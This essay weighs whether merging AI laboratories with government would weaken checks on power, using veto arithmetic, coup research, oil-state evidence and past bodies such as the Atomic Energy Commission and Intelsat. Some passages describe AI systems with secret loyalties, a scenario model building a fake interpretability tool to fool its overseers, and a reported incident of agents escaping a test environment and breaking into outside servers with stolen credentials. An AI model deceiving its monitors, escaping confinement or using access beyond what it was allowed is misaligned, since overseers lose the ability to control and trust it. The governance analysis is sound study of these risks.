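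A president's plan might need the cooperation of four bodies: an AI laboratory, a government agency, a cloud company and a telephone company. If each independently refuses 30 percent of the time, the plan fails 76 percent of the time. If the laboratory merges with the agency, and the cloud company with the telephone company, the president needs only two bodies to agree. The plan then fails 51 percent of the time, provided each merged body still refuses 30 percent of the time. If all four become one body, it fails only 30 percent of the time. These probabilities are only an illustration, but they show how four rather unreliable bodies can together provide a decent safeguard. To protect people equally well, the single merged body would have to refuse 76 percent of the time.

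In reality, refusals are correlated, because executives and officials read the same news and fear the same enemies. Suppose that each body refuses half the time in normal conditions but only a tenth of the time in a national emergency, and that half of all improper requests come during emergencies. Each body still refuses 30 percent of requests on average, but separation now helps less:

| Chance that someone blocks the plan | Four bodies | Two bodies | One body |
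|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals independent | 76% | 51% | 30% |
| Refusals correlated: normal conditions | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| Refusals correlated: emergency | 34% | 19% | 10% |
| Refusals correlated: average | 64% | 47% | 30% |
| All four always decide alike | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When refusals are correlated, merging all four bodies reduces protection by an average of 34 percentage points instead of 46. If all four would have made the same decision, merging them does not reduce protection. In an emergency, four separate bodies let most abuses through, but they still block more than three times as many as a single body would.

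A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the president needs all four, when he doesn't need every laboratory. If any one of three competing laboratories could supply the model, they stop him only if all three refuse. If each has a 30 percent chance of refusing and they decide independently, that happens 2.7 percent of the time. A single merged laboratory that was equally likely to refuse would stop him 30 percent of the time. Something like this happened between competing laboratories in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

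Organizations that do different jobs are much better at blocking an abuse outright than competitors that do the same job. Competitors can still protect people by making a dispute public, as Anthropic did, or by taking the same position, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over cryptography.

Vetoes stop good policies as well as bad ones. If each of the four bodies had a 5 percent chance of refusing to help with a sensible vaccination programme, they would block it 19 percent of the time, whereas a merged body would block it 5 percent of the time. This is a real drawback of separation, though a fairly small one if organizations refuse abuses much more often than sensible requests.

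### Fewer people who might disobey

People inside an organization can refuse orders too. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months after the dismissal.

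Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite this episode, along with soldiers who decline to join coups and employees who report wrongdoing, as evidence that human reluctance limits power. They describe three ways in which AI more capable than human experts could remove that limit:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them, whereas they have to earn the loyalty of human staff and keep earning it.
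- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, weapons research or hacking.

A merger could make each of these easier. Without a merger, a president who wanted AI officials to put his orders above the law would have to persuade a company to train them that way. An executive who wanted a hidden hold over the army would have to get his models past officials who don't work for him. If the president and the executive run the project together, they have fewer outsiders to persuade or deceive. The coup study also raises a concern about combining the laboratories, because the ministries and armed forces would then all depend on one supplier.

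Automation causes most of this harm, with or without a merger, because a government that bought robot soldiers from an independent company would also need fewer human ones. But automation only removes refusals by people, and a merger would remove refusals by organizations too. Nixon faced both kinds in 1973. Once AI has replaced most clerks and soldiers, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few left, so a merger would harm the public more then than it would today.

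AI might also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. A model trained to obey the law would not fear for its career or take bribes, and Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to train military and government systems that way. But they point out that law, orders and ordinary morality often conflict, and that in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, so somebody has to decide in advance what the model should do in those cases. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same choice, so 10,000 robots running it may all fire on a crowd or all refuse, whereas among 10,000 human soldiers some will probably refuse.

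Keeping companies separate from the government would not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk even with several equally capable companies, and they think company executives are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. All three dangers require AI much more capable than the models available when they wrote in April 2025. The two that involve loyalty also require governments and armies to have handed much of their work to AI.

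### Income that does not come from citizens

In *AI 2027*, the government ends up depending on money from AI companies, much as an oil state depends on oil. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters even if nobody plans to seize power. They argue that governments and economies serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because these institutions need human work. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Workers have received roughly 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers.

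In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organizations look after people who either bring them money or can threaten their hold on power. If AI brought in the money, a government would no longer have a financial reason to educate anyone, or to pay for human teachers even if parents much preferred them.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and they think a country that relied on AI for that much of its revenue would be in trouble. A merger could bring a government to those levels sooner. A separate company pays only the taxes it legally owes and can challenge them in court, whereas a merged body could spend the profits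 directly, without asking taxpayers or shareholders.

The comparison with oil states is useful because researchers can test it, and they have argued about the results for years. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no support for the common view that oil props up dictators. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right, because the effect of oil had changed.

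Until the late 1960s, seven western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. In the 1970s the governments of those countries seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept much worse contracts. Andersen and Ross found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When they raised the threshold for counting a country as an oil producer from $100 of oil income per person to $500, the other countries' rate was five times that of the producers.

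This is the closest historical evidence on how politics changes when a government takes over the profits of a dominant industry, and it supports the argument against merging. But it isn't a clean test. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so these governments would have become much richer even if they had left the companies alone. The earlier owners were also mostly foreign, whereas the leading American AI companies would be merging with their own government. Weinthal and Jones Luong argue that in some countries, domestic private ownership of oil or minerals would be a better way to avoid the resource curse, because it encourages institutions that constrain leaders.

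The evidence that oil money damages established democracies is weaker. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but this doesn't show that it harms democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. In the long run, most of the 12 became less democratic than the comparison suggested they would have been without the shock, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not.

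A democracy may not need strong institutions to withstand oil wealth. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) studies Timor-Leste, which became a stable democracy despite being one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that huge oil discoveries have not transformed Guyana's politics as the resource-curse theory predicts. The evidence from oil is therefore good reason to think that AI revenue would help a dictatorship survive, but much weaker reason to think that it would destroy an established democracy.

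AI could still concentrate power more than oil does. Norway's government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it relies on people to serve as soldiers, judges and clerks. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving.

Drago and Laine compare two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote political scientists who think rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear, so fewer autocracies might follow Oman's example.

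Retired people do little paid work, yet they get generous benefits in most rich democracies because they vote. Their position also depends on workers who expect to grow old themselves and on governments that still need those workers. Even so, they are a good counterexample to the theory, because their case suggests that people can lose their economic usefulness without losing everything, as long as elections decide who governs.

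In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson raises a different objection to Kulveit and his co-authors. Even if wages disappear, he argues, people will still own the companies, land and machines, and AI that follows their instructions can invest for them. So he expects capital owners, executives and officials to hold power, rather than everyone losing it. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries would let competition ruin them when a truthful AI could warn them of the danger. He may well be right, but these same people would run a merged body, so this doesn't help the rest of the public.

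Davidson also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond. The process may also never be completed, since scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted AI progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stopped while AI still needed many people working alongside it, workers would keep much of their leverage regardless of who owned the laboratories.

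### Decisions that voters and courts can't see

Voters can't punish decisions they don't know about. Kokotajlo predicted in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the first AGI would probably remain secret for months. He guessed that companies already waited about three to nine months to announce a new capability after developing it. He expected them to wait longer for AGI because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

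During that time, a few dozen people would judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide what to do about their warnings. The executives and officials would also decide which political and military uses to allow, whether the AI should report wrongdoing by the people who control it, and whose side it should take if the company and the government came into conflict.

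Kokotajlo thinks that even executives who wanted power for themselves would bring in the White House. Suppose an employee tells the press that a laboratory has secretly built something dangerous. If the President knew nothing about it, he might be alarmed and shut the project down. But if the executives have already told him and asked him to help keep it from China, his first thought will be that the employee is a traitor.

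Secrecy can also keep a case out of court. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. Four months later, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how much the government was collecting. People harmed by a merged AI project could have the same difficulty, since they would need secret evidence to prove that it had affected them.

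A company and a government can keep secrets together without merging. In 2008 Yahoo fought an order to give the government its users' data. It lost in a secret court, was threatened with a fine of $250,000 a day, and could not tell its users the full story until 2014. Yahoo's separation from the government did little for its users, but it meant that somebody argued against the order and left a record that eventually became public. If Yahoo's managers had shared control of the surveillance programme, they would have had no reason to go to court.

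Kokotajlo wants AI companies to tell the public what their models can do, publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and let thousands of outside researchers study them, though he would still keep model weights away from terrorists. The main argument for secrecy is that publicity helps enemies. Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would intensify the race, but he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. He notes that Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb during the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

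The Manhattan Project is only one case, and Congress has since set up intelligence committees with access to secret briefings. The committees help only if their members understand what they hear, and the dispute over Senator Warner's account of Mythos suggests they may not. Kokotajlo is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular remedy, but he has a strong argument that secrecy hides more from the public than from a capable foreign intelligence service, and a merger would give a laboratory the legal means and the political excuse to keep more secrets.

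### Why a separate company might be worse

People who favour a merger can argue that without one, an unelected chief executive would be in charge. A founder with extra votes may not even have to persuade other shareholders, and Davidson and colleagues note that executives have wide latitude in how they run their companies. A chief executive who replaced the company's researchers with AI might control the world's most capable workforce almost alone.

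A company might become more powerful than the government without breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues describe what they call "outgrowing the state", in which a company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the economy until it can buy most of what the country has. If the company started with 1 percent of the national income and grew by 50 percent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent, it would have half the national income after a little over 12 years. No coup would have taken place, and there would be no obvious moment for a court or an army to step in. Davidson and colleagues left this possibility out of their analysis and made no claim about how plausible it is.

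The law also restrains governments in ways it doesn't restrain companies. Judge Lin could rule for Anthropic on constitutional grounds because the punishment came from the government. A customer whom Anthropic cut off would have no constitutional claim. American courts sometimes treat a private company that acts jointly with officials as part of the state, so a merger might extend people's constitutional rights to decisions a laboratory now makes privately. Citizens can also request government records and expect Congress to hold hearings, though a classified project would escape much of this scrutiny.

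Rivalry between companies is dangerous too. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, lists race dynamics among the factors that worsen every other AI risk, because they pressure companies to release systems before testing them properly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes an unchecked race among a few huge companies that want to automate most human work, and thinks AI itself would eventually win. If he is right, preserving competition to protect citizens' leverage could leave them with none. A merged project could at least stop without a domestic rival overtaking it, though its leaders might not want to stop if it was created to beat China.

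The best argument for a merger is that it would give the public some control over AI that it doesn't have now, because voters could still hold the government half of the merged body to account in elections. Voters can't dismiss a company's chief executive if its model wrongly stops thousands of pensions, but if the President sat on the committee that ran the laboratory, they could blame him and vote for someone else.

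How much control voters kept would depend on what elections could still change. In a scenario from Qureshi's interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe, but people are getting rich and don't object. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect voting to continue formally while politicians rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass and even on what the existing law is.

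A new president would inherit control of the merged body. Voters could replace the person in charge of the AI, but every candidate with a chance of winning would have a reason to keep the power that came with the office.

These arguments show that an unsupervised company can be very dangerous, but they give weaker support for a merger, because a government can also supervise a company from outside. Aguirre wants governments to take control of AI development, but most of his proposals are outside limits: caps on computing power, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety requirements that a company must meet before it builds or releases one. Under such laws a company can still refuse the government's improper requests, and the government can still shut down a dangerous model. The case for a merger is strongest if outside supervision fails because regulators can't understand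 what the company is doing or can't act in time.

### How speed and the number of rivals change the answer

If AI takes ten or twenty years to replace most human work, many arguments against a merger are weaker. Voters would have several chances to replace the officials in charge, courts would have time to hear cases, and people would notice they were losing leverage while they still had some. It would then make sense to follow Davidson's advice and deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear. A bad merger would still do harm, but the public might be able to reverse it.

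The change could happen much faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures within weeks, which was quick for a court, but took six months to give her main ruling. Elections to the House of Representatives come every two years. In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed would carry over to AI workforces that work far faster. In a fast transition, whoever controlled the leading project at the start might have no effective opponents by the next election, so removing one of the few organizations that could still refuse would be very risky.

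The number of rival projects also matters, and it depends partly on how fast AI improves. At the pace in that estimate, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. Three companies that look like close competitors before AI automates their research could soon become one leader and two companies that can't check its work. If progress is slower, the laggards can catch up, hire away the leader's unhappy researchers and recognize its false claims.

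If several companies remain close in capability, merging all of them with the government would remove the most protection against concentrated power. If the government merged with only one, the others could still compete with the merged company and expose its mistakes, unless officials used their legal powers against those rivals, as the President does in *AI 2027*.

The opposing case is much stronger if one company is far ahead. Its executives would have enormous power even without a merger, and officials might reasonably refuse to leave that power unchecked. But only the government could then stop the company, and only the company could withhold its AI from the government, so a merger would remove both checks. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single centralized project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and protecting it against coups if a government builds one anyway.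 A merger could still be the lesser evil if the company's leaders were about to seize power or release something catastrophic and regulators had no other way to stop them.

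## Whether a merged body can check itself

If a government merges with an AI company, outsiders have to hope the partners will restrain each other. This more or less happens in *AI 2027*, where executives and officials on the Oversight Committee distrust one another enough to keep the 2028 election mostly fair. But *AI 2027* leaves many of the committee's rules vague, and small differences in those rules could decide who really ran it.

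### What an internal check needs

Suppose an official on such a committee proposes letting the governing party's campaign search what voters have told their AI assistants. An executive on the committee wants to stop this. She needs four things:

- Someone other than the people she is opposing must have appointed her, and those people must not be able to remove her.
- She must learn of the plan in time and be able to check what others tell her about it.
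- She, or her side, must be able to stop the plan by refusing.
- If the others go ahead anyway, she must be able to appeal to someone outside, such as a court or Congress, who can do something about it.

A committee that lacks one of these safeguards may benefit little from the others. If the President can replace a member the same afternoon, her refusal only delays the plan. If all her information comes from people who want the plan, she will probably vote for it. An outside appeal also guards against deals. The executives might let the campaign have the data in return for cheap electricity for their data centres, and then nobody on the committee would object.

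The committee in AI 2027 does best on access to information, since every member can read the logs of the others' dealings with the models. The logs show what members asked the AI to do, but they are less useful for detecting whether the AI is deceiving everyone. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thinking is harmless. Even in the slowdown ending, AIs write most of the safety tests for Safer-4. Because the members all have the same information, they could all make the same mistake.

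The committee does less well on appointments. At first its members owe their positions to different people, but by September 2028 the President has several allies on it and the opposition has few. Members cannot formally appeal to anyone outside the committee. They can threaten to blow the whistle, but that threat works only while Congress, the courts and the press can still put pressure on the committee.

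### Counting the votes

AI 2027 doesn't say how many votes the committee needs for a decision. The committee votes 6–4 on what to do about Agent-4 in both endings, so a simple majority of its ten members is apparently enough. Only two members have to change sides to turn the ending in which almost everyone dies into the one in which people survive.

After the merger, the committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The table shows who could approve a proposal if each side voted as a bloc.

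| Members | Votes needed for a simple majority | Who can approve a proposal | If the President can dismiss the officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 executives, 5 officials | 6 | One side plus at least one member of the other | The President and one executive |
| 10 executives, 5 officials | 8 | The executives alone | The executives alone |
| 5 executives, 10 officials | 8 | The officials alone | The President alone |
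| 10 executives, 10 officials | 11 | One side plus at least one member of the other | The President and one executive |

A one-seat advantage is enough for one side to control the body. With six executives and five officials, a majority is six, so the executives could decide everything if they voted together. In 30 of the 36 combinations that fit the scenario's numbers, one side is larger and can outvote the other in this way. Members won't always vote with their side, and AI 2027 probably has both worried and reckless people on each. But they are most likely to vote with their side when one side wants more power for itself, which is when the other side most needs to be able to stop it.

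Equal numbers create a different problem, because they allow ties. If five members want to shut down Agent-4 and five don't, a motion to shut it down fails, and so does a motion to keep using it. The result depends on which motion is put to a vote, so whoever writes the agenda could decide what happens to the model.

A unanimity rule would let any member block a proposal, however many others supported it. This would protect a minority much better, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the committee wanted to fix a harmless error in the Spec, and each of 20 members independently had a 5 percent chance of objecting. At least one would object 64 percent of the time. A member who benefited from a flaw in the Spec could also block every attempt to fix it.

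The President's power to dismiss officials changes the result under either rule. If he can replace any official who disagrees with him, he effectively controls all the officials' votes. Under majority rule, he then needs to persuade only one executive on a committee of five officials and five executives, and none if there are ten officials and five executives. Under unanimity he still needs every executive, but the officials' vetoes last only until he replaces them. If OpenBrain's chief executive could likewise dismiss the other executives, two people would effectively control all the votes on a committee of ten.

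In the scenario, changes to the Spec require "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee". This could mean that every member must agree, or that the whole committee must vote, so that no chairman or subcommittee can change the Spec alone. The two 6–4 votes make the second reading more likely, though neither was about the Spec. On that reading, the majority could rewrite the rules that determine whose orders the AI obeys.

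A better rule would require a majority of the executives and a majority of the officials, voting separately. Each side could then block the other, without every individual having a veto. The rule would still fail if the President could pick a majority of the officials, so they would need fixed terms or someone other than the President to appoint them.

### Three bodies that mixed public and private power

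Governments have tried such arrangements before. The Atomic Energy Commission ran America's nuclear programme with private contractors. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, combines a public board with regional banks owned by private banks. Intelsat was an international organization that owned a worldwide satellite system.

| | Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–75 | Federal Reserve, current rules | Intelsat, rules of 1964 |
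|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The President and Senate chose five commissioners | The President and Senate choose seven governors, and regional boards choose twelve bank presidents with the governors' approval | Each country chose its own representative |
| Information | The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress informed | Governors and bank presidents discuss interest rates together | Members had free access to technical data |
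| Power to refuse | The commission could deny a reactor permit, and contractors could leave | The governors have seven of the twelve votes on interest rates | The United States had a veto but needed allied votes for important decisions |
| Outside appeal | Congress and the courts, though secrecy limited both | Congress, which can change the law | Member governments, which would renegotiate the rules |

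The Atomic Energy Commission's best check was a commissioner who could go to Congress. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted that a new type of reactor could operate near Detroit without danger to the public. The commission kept their report from the public and approved construction. But one commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told members of Congress about these doubts, and the President could not legally dismiss him merely for disagreeing. Congress didn't stop the reactor, but in 1957 it passed a law that made the advisers' reports public and required public hearings on new reactors. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

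The contractors were a much weaker check. They could leave, and the chemical company DuPont gave up running the Hanford plutonium works in 1946, just before the commission took over. But a contractor that stayed had little reason to object, because the government owned the plants and covered most of the risk. In December 1949, while General Electric was running Hanford, the plant released a large amount of radioactive iodine for a military experiment. People living downwind learned of this in 1986.

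Congress's joint committee failed more slowly. Its nine senators and nine representatives had access to secrets and unusual power over legislation. But they wanted a large nuclear industry as much as the commission did, and the commission was supposed to promote reactors as well as make them safe. Opponents of nuclear power made better use of the public hearings. In 1972 some of the commission's own experts testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling systems, doubts their superiors had played down. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and made a separate agency responsible for safety. It abolished the joint committee in 1977.

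The Federal Reserve shows the value of protection from dismissal. In December 1965 its governors voted 4–3 to raise a key interest rate against President Johnson's wishes. Johnson summoned the chairman, William McChesney Martin, to his Texas ranch to complain, but the increase stood. But this protection didn't always make governors independent. President Nixon pressed Martin's successor, Arthur Burns, for easy money before the 1972 election, and Burns largely provided it, although economists disagree about how much the pressure mattered.

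The Federal Reserve's regional banks once had more power to refuse, and their refusals could do harm. In March 1933, while depositors were draining gold from New York, the Chicago bank refused to lend to the New York bank. Within days President Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country. The panic had many causes, but Congress concluded that the system needed central control, and in 1935 it gave the governors in Washington a majority on the committee that buys and sells government bonds.

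Private banks still elect six of the nine directors of each regional bank. The law limits what they gain from this by capping their dividends and barring them from selling their shares, but some conflicts of interest remain. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank was a director of the San Francisco regional bank, which supervised his own bank, until Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Directors don't take part in supervision, and his seat may have made no difference. But AI company executives who sat on a joint committee would be much closer to decisions about their own models.

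### Intelsat as a model for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model because it let the United States lead without always deciding alone. Under the 1964 rules, votes depended on expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the United States could then outvote Europe with the support of those three countries.

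The Europeans also got a promise to renegotiate the rules within a few years, and this was Intelsat's most successful check. At first COMSAT, a private American company, both voted for the United States and managed the system. The President appointed only three of its 15 directors, but according to GAO, three federal agencies instructed it how to represent the country. Abbott Washburn, who led the American side for most of the renegotiation, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that it took 27 months. The resulting agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

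Intelsat was less able to restrain a powerful member that wanted to leave the common system. Any country that planned a rival satellite network had to ask Intelsat whether the network would do it serious economic harm, but Intelsat's answer was only a recommendation. By 1985 American regulators had approved private competitors, and Washburn said the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected, because the agreement had no sanctions.

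Customers also had no seat at Intelsat. The OECD noted that Intelsat's owners were mainly national telephone operators and accounted for over 90 percent of its use. The voting rules protected these operators from each other but did not protect a family paying too much for an international call. Citizens might feel similarly unprotected by a committee of executives and officials.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to propose a plan, which it describes as tentative. Nine democracies would found the project and contract companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including changes to the most basic parts of the Spec and releases of model weights, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United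 States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

The plan also gives the allies some physical power to refuse. Leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could put the parts together unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These powers are much stronger than a vote the majority can ignore. But half the data centres would be in the United States, and American engineers might be able to disable the switches or copy the weights while the model was running.

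The renegotiation would also come late. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat's members could wait because satellites developed slowly. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, whoever controlled the project would have little reason to renegotiate.

### Regulators who side with the industry

People who distrust government control have a strong objection to all these designs. Officials who work closely with an industry often start to protect it from competitors and critics, which economists call regulatory capture. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer uses the economist Alfred Kahn's work to argue that this would happen with AI.

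Kahn explained in 1971 how a regulator could come to side with the companies it regulates without being bribed. A commission responsible for an industry's performance needs the existing companies to provide the service, and the public blames the commission if one of them fails. So the commission gradually comes to treat the companies' interests as the public's. A few years later, President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974, the board had received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and had approved none. Kahn decided that the board should be abolished, and Congress abolished it.

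The pressure on a joint AI committee would be stronger. An official who had voted for a model would have to admit his own mistake if he later called it dangerous. He would also depend on the company for evidence and might hope to work there later. Thierer argues that pressure would also run in the other direction, with officials who have a stake in AI companies trying to influence what the companies' models say, just as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage.

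The best reply is that the risk of capture should lead us to design oversight carefully rather than go without it. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Competition can lower fares, but passengers can't easily tell which airliner has a dangerous flaw, and customers are no better placed to judge an AI model. Safety regulators can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries' regulators were able to ground the plane before the FAA did because they were separate from it.

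Kahn's argument is therefore strongest against a merger, because it applies to officials responsible for an industry's success. A regulator with no duty to promote AI and no seat on the company's board has less reason to defend it. Thierer himself accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to government ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission's history also supports this conclusion, since Congress improved the arrangement by separating safety from promotion.

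### Checks that use the AI itself

AI might also make it easier for members of a merged body to watch each other. The simplest example is the open logs in AI 2027, but these would be far too long for people to read. By February 2028, the project has 400,000 copies of Safer-3 thinking at 75 times human speed, which is as much thinking as 30 million people could do without sleeping. The members' AI assistants would have to search the logs for them. If those assistants were also copies of Safer-3, a hidden loyalty in the model could affect the search too. A weaker model or one from another developer would be safer to use. In AI 2027, weaker models search Agent-4's messages for lies.

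The logs would protect the public more if people outside the committee could read them. Opposition leaders would have the strongest motive to find abuses. But they would also see the President's questions about a military crisis, and he would probably stop asking the AI anything he wanted to hide. A court could instead open particular records when someone showed good reason to suspect wrongdoing. The remaining logs could become public after a delay, as transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings do after five years.

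Equal access for both parties has a similar weakness, because the committee would still control the model. AI 2027 warns that an AI could give a rival advice that looks helpful while secretly serving someone else. The opposition could test for this by asking the same questions through the government's account and its own, but only if the government cooperated. The opposition would be better off with a copy of the model on its own computers and experts who could examine it. Courts would need the same, because a judge can't decide whether a model has secret instructions if her only expert evidence comes from that model.

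A more ambitious idea is to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Anthropic takes this approach in its January 2026 constitution, which is the Spec for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic notes there that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power is subject to real checks, and the person is acting openly.

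If this training works, an executive could no longer rely on the AI to carry out a coup. The AI's refusals could replace some of those lost when machines take over people's jobs. But the training might be hard to apply, because someone could ask a model to rank civil servants for an efficiency review, find vacancies in the police and draft an emergency order, all in separate conversations. Each task might look lawful, and no single conversation would reveal the whole plan.

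The people who own the model could also train it differently. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, so Claude may object to new training but should not sabotage it. This rule is reasonable, since a model with bad values might otherwise prevent anyone from fixing them. But it also means that the owner can replace a model that refuses an order with a more obedient version, much as the President can dismiss an official. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and a special version for an army might have other rules.

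AI 2027 describes how an executive could exploit this power. If the Spec tells the AI to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. The order would probably be legal, so an AI trained only to follow the law might carry it out. The committee's rule against unapproved changes to future AIs' goals bars individual members from doing this on their own, but it doesn't apply if the committee approves the change.

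An outside body would therefore have to approve changes to the rules about seizing power, and outside experts would have to test whether the finished model follows those rules. Some officials will see such a model as a danger in itself. In Anthropic's case, Judge Katsas worried about models that stop working during a military operation. A narrow rule against seizures of power would interfere with fewer lawful orders than a general instruction to do what seems right, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a seizure in a disputed election.

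### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law published on June 2, relies mainly on outside testing. OpenAI says that democratic governments should make the rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. The proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. The center could recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to release the model. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

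The blueprint would give the government much better information than it has now. Certified outside experts would periodically examine the largest developers' internal models, their security and their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. These examinations would include secret models of the kind that OpenBrain's testers never saw. Companies would also have to hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents.

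However, the blueprint gives the government very little power to refuse a release. A company that thought a model was worth the risk could publish a bad evaluation and release the model anyway. Publicity might stop it if customers or investors cared enough. OpenAI proposes starting this way because the center first needs experts, money and a reputation for competence. That is sensible, since a weak agency with a veto could block good models for months or let a president use approval to punish a company. But the blueprint doesn't promise a veto once the center is ready.

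The center would also not be very independent. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member, so a president who was close to a company could pressure the evaluators. Each company would hire its own auditor, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. This would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but the public could no longer turn to California, New York or Illinois for stronger protection if the federal government sided with the industry.

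### Employees as a check

The blueprint would protect employees from retaliation if they went to company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities" with credible concerns about severe risks. Four months later, a dispute at OpenAI showed that a lot could depend on which authorities count as appropriate.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety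 Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

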